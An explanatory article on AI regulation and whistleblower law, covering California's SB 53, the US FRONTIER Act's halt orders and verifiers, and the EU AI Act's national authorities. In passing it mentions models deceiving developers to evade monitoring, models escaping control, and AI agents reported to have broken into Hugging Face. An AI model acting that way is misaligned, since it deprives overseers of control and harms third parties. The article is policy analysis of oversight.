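# AI regulators and whistleblower protection for AI workers: what the laws require

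## What are AI regulators and whistleblower laws for?

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power to make AI companies give information, change their conduct or pay penalties. A whistleblower law makes it illegal for an employer to punish a worker for reporting wrongdoing or danger they learned about at work. Legislators have long used both tools in nuclear power, aviation and finance, and are now extending them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

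AI regulators and whistleblower laws respond to the same problem, although the first belong to administrative law and the second to employment law. A frontier developer knows far more about its models than the public or the state does, and much of that knowledge is relevant to whether the models are safe.

### What developers know and governments do not

A developer knows more than outsiders about what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on the company's own tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, calls these gaps "information asymmetries" and counts them among the main obstacles to sound policy. Outsiders can't realistically get this information by training a comparable model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold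 a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

The gap is widest for those internal systems. When a model is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only by the company's own staff leaves no such public evidence, so a regulator cannot independently find out that it exists or what it can do. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must file trial protocols before testing begins. Internal models also often run with fewer safeguards. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any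 request, and may let a model change code or start training runs.

Companies have good reasons for some of the secrecy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that details of how a company uses and guards its internal models could expose its methods to competitors. They could also help attackers, or models pursuing aims their developers never intended, to get around the safeguards. These are fair reasons not to publish everything, but they are much weaker when a company is reporting to a regulator in confidence.

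Developers understand their own models poorly, so even a regulator with all of their files would not know everything about those models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current tests do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use, and that models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere. Disclosure laws cannot solve that problem, but they can solve the simpler one of a company keeping a worrying result to itself.

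### Regulators, institutes and promises

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models and advise on them but usually can't compel a company to act. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the first such institute, states that "The Institute is not a regulator". The institute would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Now called the AI Security Institute, it still describes itself as a research organisation within government. If its staff find that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, they can warn ministers but can't order the developer to delay its release.

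The founding paper also said that most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, and that governments had no way to verify the results. An institute can help with this only as far as companies cooperate. A regulator can demand the results if its statute gives it that power, but regulators' powers vary a great deal from one law to the next.

There is a similar distinction between binding law and voluntary commitments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is a binding law. Since January 2026 it has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report on each new model. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that the state's Attorney General enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per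 violation. Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no such penalty of its own. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to widen outside evaluators' access to the company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that within a month, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed said publicly that they worried it might backtrack. OpenAI maintains that it stands by the promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary AI commitments but not others.

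In practice the distinction is less clear, because a binding law can let a company write its own rules. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but each developer writes the criteria for when a changed model requires new disclosures. Kwon and Casper note that a long run of small changes may therefore require no new disclosures if the company classes each one as immaterial. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's published safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, argues in an essay on his resignation that the industry has to look beyond particular rules and new laws to the culture of the companies. The blogger Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes the essay with approval and adds that no workable set of rules can stop people determined to game it. That seems right, but it is hardly a reason to prefer voluntary promises, since they are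 even easier to game.

### Why each tool needs the other

Regulators can use a power to demand documents only if they know which documents to demand. Kwon and Casper illustrate this problem with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US federal bill that would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The department would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about. A company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill's duties, and the department would find out only if an employee reported it or the company eventually released the system. California's law has a milder version of the same weakness. The largest developers send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal models, but not the underlying test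 data, and the law provides no independent check on the summaries' accuracy.

An employee who has seen the data can supply that check. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, call whistleblower programmes a possible "force multiplier" for regulation, since they make each rule harder to break unnoticed. There is decent evidence for this from other fields. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin cites federal fraud statistics in which whistleblowers' tips account for around 70% of the civil money the US government recovered between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. That figure should be lowered before it is applied to AI, because much of what worries AI workers is not a well-defined wrong with money to recover, as fraud on the government is.

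Whistleblowers also depend on regulators, because a report must reach someone with the staff to understand it and the power to act on it. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found that doubt about whether anyone would act, fear of retaliation, and social pressure were each an obstacle to coming forward in between 40% and 80% of cases. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of cases. The sample is small and comes from lists of famous cases, all of which ended in a successful report, so it can't show how many people kept quiet. It does suggest that a regulator that doesn't read its tips will soon receive fewer of them.

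Still, whistleblower protection can be useful without much AI regulation. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue for it even where hardly any AI regulation exists, because it costs companies almost nothing (they need only refrain from retaliating) and gives government information it would otherwise lack. A legislature can learn from a report even if no regulator had the power to act on it, though the danger reported may continue.

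Informants cannot replace inspections either. An insider has to recognise a problem, realise that the authorities would care about it, and risk their career to report it. Even then, the authorities learn about one problem and little about how the company normally operates.

### The worker's position without a statute

Most employment in the United States, including in California, is "at will", meaning the employer may end it at any time for any reason that no law or contract forbids. A company can fire an evaluator because her manager dislikes her, and she has no claim. Whistleblower statutes add reporting wrongdoing to the list of forbidden reasons. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts such protections in over fifty federal statutes, most of them limited to one industry or one kind of wrongdoing. Congress has not yet passed one for AI.

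Contracts can further restrict what workers say. Under a confidentiality agreement, a worker promises not to reveal the company's information, so an evaluator who emails unpublished test scores to a journalist breaks it. Under a non-disparagement agreement, a worker promises not to criticise the company. An engineer who writes after leaving that his old employer rushes its safety tests may break this agreement even if every fact he mentions is already public. In 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad versions of both agreements or lose equity they had already earned. It apologised and dropped the practice after the press reported it. A court might well refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but as Bullock and Arnold observe, the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the lawsuit would fail. Newer whistleblower laws therefore tend to address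 contracts directly. California's law, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects.

### Five questions for any whistleblower law

Whether a statute helps a particular worker comes down to five questions:

1. Whom does it protect?
2. What must the report be about?
3. To whom must the report go?
4. How does the worker prove retaliation?
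5. What can the worker recover?

The first four work as a series of gates. A worker who fails at any of them has no claim under that statute, however serious the danger she reported. (She may have one under another statute, which is why lawyers in this field look at several at once.)

Whether a whistleblower law protects a worker often depends on their job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects every employee who reports a breach of it. If the report is about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, the act protects only "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

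The second tier exists because of lawful danger, meaning a serious risk that violates no existing rule. Suppose a model can plan a crippling attack on a power grid, no statute forbids releasing it, and an employee warns the government. A law that protects only reports of illegality does not cover that employee. AI workers made this complaint in their 2024 "right to warn" letter. The complaint is especially strong in AI because the technology moves faster than legislation. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine safety test shows that its new model can be persuaded to carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider flimsy, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold still find it "highly uncertain" that the company has broken the law.

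Protection for workers who report dangers that break no law could be abused, because "danger" is a vague term. An aggrieved employee could disclose trade secrets and claim to be giving a warning. Legislators have mostly responded by limiting which dangers qualify and who can receive the reports. California requires reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Some of the gravest fears about AI concern future systems and are speculative almost by definition, so a worker who reports one of them may well be unprotected.

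Whistleblowers can report to people or bodies inside or outside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients. For covered employees, SB 53 lists the Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the worker, and covered colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem, but not journalists.

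Many cases depend on what each side can prove about the employer's reasons, because an employer rarely says that it is punishing a report. Numerous U.S. federal statutes use the contributing-factor test. The worker must show only that the report more likely than not played some part in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove that it would have done the same anyway, by "clear and convincing evidence", which is a considerably higher standard. So if a company making real budget cuts picks an evaluator for redundancy partly because her complaint had made her awkward to work with, she meets her side of the test. In the leading case, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a bank analyst who lost his job after complaining of pressure to skew his research did not have to show that anyone bore him ill will.

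A worker's remedies range from a court order and legal fees to her old job, lost wages and damages. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would offer reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### An example worker

An example makes the differences between these laws easier to see. Suppose an evaluator at a frontier developer in California tests models for dangerous abilities, and she discovers that the company left a dangerous test result out of a published safety report. She tells her manager, and later a state official. Five weeks after she tells the official, the company dismisses her.

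The facts are invented but plausible. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext, and the company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Her order of events is also typical. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported to someone inside the organisation, and over 80% had gone outside it by their last report.

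Her case could depend on small details. The omission may break a disclosure law, or it may be dangerous but lawful. The "state official" could be the Attorney General or someone at an agency the statute doesn't mention. The five weeks look suspicious, but they count for little if whoever dismissed her didn't know about either report.

Three variants change the facts one at a time. In the first, an engineer on an unrelated team notices the omission after coming across the result in a shared folder. He knows exactly what the evaluator knows, but risk assessment isn't part of his job.

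The second variant is an evaluator employed by an outside testing organisation. Outsiders sometimes see this kind of material. For example, OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records after its AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer can't dismiss another organisation's employee, but it can stop working with the organisation. KJZZ reported that Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, feared OpenAI would stop working with METR.

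In the third variant, the original evaluator does the same job for the same company in Paris or London. At-will employment is an American doctrine and does not apply to her there. SB 53 does not protect her there either. Its protection is part of California's Labor Code and, as the Institute for Law & AI reads it, covers only people whose employment contracts fall under Californian law.

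## What powers can an AI regulator be given?

The evaluator in the example told a state official that her employer had left a dangerous test result out of a safety report. What the official can do depends on the powers the legislature has given the agency. These range from keeping a list of developers, the weakest, to ordering a developer to switch off a model, the strongest. Most of these powers appear in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July. Congress has not passed it, but it is detailed enough to show how the powers would work.

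### Powers to find things out

A register lets the regulator see which companies exist and whom to contact, and requires little more of each company than filling in a form. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of developers that, over three years, spent at least $1 billion on AI and took in more than $50 million in revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the accompanying duty to disclose who owns each developer. But a developer must meet both financial thresholds, so one that has raised billions and sold nothing would not be on the register.

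The power to demand documents goes further, but using it takes staff time and legal fees and puts trade secrets at some risk. The regulator still has to know what to ask for. A request for the safety report would miss the evaluator's result, while a request for every test of the model's dangerous abilities should produce it. Senators working on a separate bill considered letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The company would then have to find the evidence, but it would naturally choose evidence that makes it look good.

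Incident-reporting rules require a company to tell the regulator when something goes wrong, without being asked. How much the regulator learns depends on which incidents the law covers. Three of the four kinds listed in the FRONTIER Act require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of the model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began during such a test.

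A regulator with access to the model itself can run its own tests, and could reproduce the evaluator's missing result without relying on anyone else's documents. Access takes up the company's engineers' time and exposes an unreleased model to outsiders. Access is also becoming less informative. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they behave as they do.

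A regulator can be given the power to send inspectors into a company to read original records and talk to staff, as federal inspectors do at nuclear plants. Inspection is the most intrusive way to gather information and the most likely to uncover what a company never submitted. It also helps employees speak up, since an evaluator who would never write to a regulator might answer an inspector's question.

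### Powers to change what a company does

A corrective order requires a company to fix a particular problem. The evaluator's employer might have to republish its report with the result included, or block the dangerous use until it improves its safeguards. The order places little burden on the company if the problem is narrow, but the regulator has to understand the problem well enough to specify a remedy.

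Fines need less technical knowledge, but rich companies can absorb them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says that fines are often just a line in a technology company's annual budget. Whether that is true depends on the size of the fine relative to the company's revenue. Most breaches of the FRONTIER Act would carry fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation lasting a year. That maximum would be more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company just above the bill's top-tier threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it would be about 0.7%. Setting the cap as a share of revenue avoids this problem.

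Under a licensing system, a company needs the regulator's permission before it develops or deploys a model. Andrew Tutt made an early case for licensing in *An FDA for Algorithms*, named after the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. He argued that criminal law and lawsuits would not be enough to regulate complex algorithms, and that a federal agency should approve certain classes of new algorithm before they go on the market. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes licences to deploy a model from licences to develop one. Deployment licences resemble those in other risky industries, but they come too late if someone steals or leaks the model before release. The paper judged that licensing might be excessive for the systems of 2023 but could become warranted once models posed severe enough risks to the public.

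Supporters of licensing think it would also produce knowledge. AI Now Institute cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to its project, who argues that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. By this reasoning, a developer that cannot sell a model without evidence of safety will gather that evidence. The analogy is limited because current AI tests predict real behaviour much less reliably than a good drug trial does. The FDA also doesn't always require trials. Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market by a route that mainly requires them to be equivalent to devices already on sale.

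The drawback of licensing is that it delays releases. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more damage than delaying a medicine, because the model might help with everything from reading scans to finding security flaws. The FRONTIER Act does not require a licence to release a model. The advocacy group ARI objects that this leaves developers to decide whether a risky model's benefits justify its dangers, even though they have a strong incentive to release it.

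### How a halt order works

A halt order is a binding order to stop training, releasing or running a model. A developer can lose its main product overnight under such an order, so the provisions that authorize one consist largely of limits on its use. The FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress set very different limits. The draft leaked in October 2026, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported complaints that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The table also draws on an analysis of the draft by Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

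| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | A foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Secretary's request |
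| Proof | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing | The government must prove its case and show that nothing milder would work |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | 45 days, then the government must prove its case again |
| Review | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court | The judge decides afresh, without deferring to the department |

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on 1 March. He needs only a preliminary view that the danger exists, and if the danger is urgent enough, he need not warn the company first. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the department then has thirty days to hold it and decide, which takes the case to 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April, but before then the Secretary can issue a final order, with written findings, that lasts another 90 days. A court can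 consider whether the evidence justified stopping the model only after he issues the final order, although constitutional challenges can go to court earlier. The court can overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A developer could therefore lose six weeks of business before a judge looked at the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the case would go to a judge first, and the model could keep running until the judge ruled.

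The FRONTIER Act order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade it by slightly retraining and renaming the model. The order could be partial, for example barring one group of customers or one use. Defying it would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could mean prison. The order would not help if the company had no technical means of stopping the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep that ability and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

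### A 10% chance of disaster

A hypothetical example shows why the standard of proof matters. A developer is about to release a model, and there is a 10% chance that criminals will use it for a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. A three-month halt would let the company improve its safeguards and cut the chance to 1%, but it would cost the company and its customers $3 billion.

Releasing the model now carries an expected loss of $10 billion (10% of $100 billion). Halting it leaves an expected loss of $1 billion and adds $3 billion for the delay, or $4 billion in total. On average, the halt saves $6 billion. More generally, a halt is worth its cost when

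(p − q) × H > C

where p is the chance of the harm without a halt, q the chance after one, H the size of the harm and C the cost of the delay. With these numbers, any halt that cuts the chance by more than three percentage points pays for itself.

If the statute lets the regulator act only when the catastrophe is more likely than not, the regulator loses, because the probability is only 10 per cent. It would lose even if the attack would do $10 trillion of damage, because the size of the harm is not part of the test.

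The problem is what the regulator has to prove. If it instead had to prove that the model more likely than not carries *at least a 5% risk* of catastrophe, a regulator with good evidence for 10% would win. The FRONTIER Act seems closer to this version, since the Secretary must find a "foreseeable and material risk", not that a disaster is on its way. But the risk must also be "present or impending", and a judge could take that to mean the disaster itself must be close. Anthropic's draft uses the same phrase, and Wiblin finds it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within the next year would satisfy it. A legislature that wants such a risk to count would do well to say so, perhaps by setting a minimum probability.

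### The case for a strict test

The calculation assumes that the 10% chance is known. Regulators have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it, so in practice they would be choosing between experts. Suppose the company's experts say the chance is 1%, and that the halt would reduce it to 0.1%. Then the halt prevents an expected $0.9 billion of damage at a cost of $3 billion and is a mistake. If the regulator gives the 1% and 10% estimates equal weight, the average expected benefit is $4.95 billion and the halt goes ahead, almost entirely because of the 10% estimate. Anyone who produces an alarming enough estimate can push a regulator that works this way into wrongful orders.

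Even a regulator whose estimates are perfect will look wrong most of the time if it stops models that have a 10% chance of causing harm, because nine in ten of them would have done none. Those orders were still sensible when the regulator made them, but it will have trouble convincing the customers who lost a service they relied on, or the hospital that could have used the model.

Political abuse is a more immediate worry. In 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and later forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The administration forced the suspension by using export controls, which were not designed to restrain dangerous AI. Wiblin strongly opposes Anthropic's draft, but he accepts that hostile officials would probably use broad discretion to extract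 political concessions from the company while ignoring dangerous research elsewhere. An independent judge is an obvious safeguard against such abuse.

But involving a judge does not help if the Secretary refuses to act. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that a case could go ahead without the Secretary.

These are good reasons for time limits and early court review, but weaker reasons for requiring near-certainty before a first, short order, because much of the damage from a wrongful order depends on how long it lasts. It makes more sense to allow a brief halt on modest evidence and require better evidence to extend it. The FRONTIER Act roughly does this, though its supporters should explain why no court can examine the evidence during the first stage.

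### Four ways to organise the work

Tutt argued that one dedicated federal agency should hold these powers, because the job needs expertise, uniform rules and political independence. A single agency can also compare what different developers tell it, but if it is badly run, there may be nobody else to notice.

The second design leaves AI regulation to existing regulators. A medicines regulator handles medical AI and a banking regulator handles AI in lending, while a central office shares expertise and looks for gaps. These regulators already know their industries, and they will have to deal with AI in any case because, as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) observes, it could disrupt existing oversight of health care and pharmaceuticals. But the general-purpose models behind these applications don't belong to any one industry, so if such a model can help someone build a bioweapon,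 no sector regulator is clearly responsible for it.

Market surveillance comes from product law. The manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements, sometimes with an outside body, and keeps the paperwork. A public authority then inspects products on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market. This is cheap and works well for products such as toasters, because engineers agree on what makes a toaster safe. It works much less well for a frontier model used only by the developer's own staff, because the model never reaches the market.

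Private verifiers are the newest of the four ideas. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators, which compete to sell their services to AI companies. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic.) Competition is meant to produce better methods of oversight than a ministry would. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this idea and predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more of the work.

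Companies may choose the most lenient verifier. Hadfield and Clark's scheme would stop verifiers from competing over how well they achieve public goals, but this works only if the government checks how well they do. Anthropic's draft would have evaluators register with the government but need no licence. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act requires licences, and the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had passed turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

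An industry body can play a similar role to a government regulator. American stockbrokers, for example, answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that a federal agency oversees. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body to vet AI models, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Governments can mix these designs. The FRONTIER Act, for example, combines a new office in the Commerce Department with licensed verifiers. Sector regulators and market surveillance leave the largest gaps in oversight of frontier models, so the choice for those models is probably between an agency that inspects developers itself and one that supervises private inspectors.

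### Objections to a dedicated agency

Critics worry about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* raises this risk and that of "check-box certification", where approval becomes a formality. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable to capture because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The best reply is that the alternatives are no safer. A verifier paid by developers has even more reason to please them, and an agency at least answers to a legislature. Conflict-of-interest rules and outside audits can reduce the risk in both cases.

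The complaint that regulators are slow is strongest against licensing, because the company has to wait while the agency decides. It is much weaker against registers, incident reports or inspections, which don't hold anything up. An agency that can update its rules in months is also faster than the legislature that would otherwise have to update them.

Duplication is also a fair worry, since a hospital's AI tool could answer to a medical regulator and an AI regulator with different ideas about testing. A workable division has the new agency regulate the development of general models and leaves their uses to sector regulators. The FRONTIER Act goes further for emergencies by making its halt order the only way any federal official can stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This prevents conflicting orders but leaves officials without a backup.

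Regulation could also entrench the largest firms. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that they can afford lawyers and survive delays, while startups, universities and open-source developers can't. Exempting smaller developers addresses much of this concern. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. But this means a small company with a dangerous model would get lighter supervision than a large company with the same model.

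### Who controls the regulator

An agency may not use any of the powers described so far if the wrong person runs it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, would appoint the Under Secretary who runs the new office. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before finding that a model is dangerous enough to halt, but could ignore the advice. An alternative is a commission whose members come from both parties and serve overlapping fixed terms, so that no single president chooses them all. Commissions are slower, which is a drawback when a regulator must decide within days whether to halt a model.

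The rules on dismissal matter at least as much. An official whom a minister can sack at any time will consider the minister's reaction before ordering a politically favoured company to do anything. A statute can restrict dismissal to stated causes, such as neglect of duty, although in the United States the President's constitutional authority over executive officials limits Congress's power to do this. Some object on democratic grounds that voters have little control over a regulator whom nobody can remove.

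An agency needs rule-making authority to keep up with the technology. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and define which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures. California's SB 53 leaves that definition to each developer. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with computing power below the threshold, the regulator would need a new law from Congress to cover it.

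## What does the EU AI Act require of regulators?

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators many of the same powers, has applied in stages since February 2025. It treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained program, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, and a system is a product that runs on a model, such as ChatGPT or a tool that ranks job applicants. National authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises what the act calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products.

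The EU amended the act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify it. The law was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave the AI Office more power but postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. The rules for tools used in hiring, education and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. So for another year national authorities will have strong powers but few rules to enforce. For now, they can mainly enforce bans on practices such as social scoring, and duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI. On 2 December 2026 the bans expanded to cover systems that make child sexual abuse material or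 sexual images of real people without their consent.

### What each country must set up

*Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires each member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. Market surveillance authorities enforce the rules once a product is on the market. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the outside bodies that check some products before sale. One organisation may do both jobs. Each member state must also choose a market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the Commission and other member states.

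These authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias". But Article 70 does not require fixed terms for their heads or limit a minister's power to sack them, so each government decides how much independence its regulator has in practice. The act is stricter about AI for policing, border control, courts and elections, where *Article 74*, in the European Commission's text, requires a country to choose its data protection authority, or another body with the same legal guarantees, as the regulator.

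Article 70 is more specific about expertise and requires each authority to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Governments must review these needs every year. Every two years, starting in August 2025, they must also report to the Commission on their authorities' funding and staff and say whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, a committee of member states, which can make recommendations. This process puts little pressure on a government that underfunds its regulator, because the government assesses its own funding and the Board responds with recommendations.

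### Which countries have done it

EU countries had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. On 15 April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a confirmed single point of contact for only five of the 27 countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had named one but not finished adopting the decision. The other 19 entries were blank.

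A blank entry doesn't prove that a country had no regulator, because the list covers only contact points and is updated late. Germany's entry was blank, but the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* now describes a German contact point at that agency, which would bring the total to at least six. The Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules for companies by 12 to 16 months, depending on the type of system, and one reason it gives is that governments missed their deadline for setting up national authorities.

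Four countries show how different the arrangements can be:

- Spain set up a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023. Its staff work only on AI, but it has to learn about every industry that uses AI, and in April its designation was still pending.
- Germany gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. It has long experience of disputes with large companies, although AI must compete with its other work.
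- Italy uses two existing government agencies. The digital agency, AgID, approves the outside checkers, while the cybersecurity agency, ACN, supervises the market.
- Ireland spreads the work over more than a dozen existing bodies, including its central bank and its data protection commission. The Commission's list names the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment as the contact point.

Ireland's choice of a minister as a regulator fits poorly with the Act's requirement that regulators be independent, because the same minister is supposed to attract technology companies to Ireland. The conflict would matter more if the minister, rather than the AI Office, supervised frontier models. Italy may get less than it hopes from its cybersecurity agency, because the agency doesn't supervise the models most capable of hacking either.

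The four arrangements are more alike than they look because Article 74 normally gives AI in regulated products to the authority that already oversees those products, and AI in financial services to the financial supervisor. So even Spain's agency will share the work with other authorities. Countries have the most freedom to choose who oversees uses that had no product regulator before, such as recruitment and education.

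### A case from complaint to fine

Suppose that in 2028 a Spanish company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The company has 600 employees and an annual turnover of €100 million, and it built the tool on an American developer's general-purpose model. A rejected applicant complains to AESIA that the tool marks women down. (Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the act may complain.)

AESIA starts by asking for documents. Article 74 gives it full access to the company's technical documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the tool, remotely if that is easier. To get the source code, AESIA must give reasons and show that it needs the code to judge whether the tool complies with the high-risk requirements. It must also have already tried checks based on the documents and data, or found them insufficient. These limits protect trade secrets without hindering the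 investigation much, because a good test often reveals more about an AI tool's biases than its code does.

EU product law lets AESIA obtain the tool under a false identity and take it apart to test it. AESIA could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings. Suppose the women rank lower and the cause seems to lie in the American model, over which AESIA has no authority. If AESIA has made every appropriate effort to get the information it needs about the model and failed, it can turn to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

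AESIA then orders the company to correct the tool, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Under Article 79 of the act, the company has at most 15 working days to comply. If it does too little, AESIA can ban or withdraw the tool in Spain, and must tell the Commission and the other 26 member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must restrict the tool too. If one does object, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

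AESIA could demand changes even if the tool broke no rule. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the act but still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU has therefore dealt with the lawful danger problem for regulators.

The fine is in addition to any order. For breaches of the high-risk rules, Article 99 of the act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. The Spanish company is a small mid-cap, so its maximum is 3% of its €100 million turnover, or €3 million, compared with €15 million before the Omnibus.

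### Authorities that protect fundamental rights

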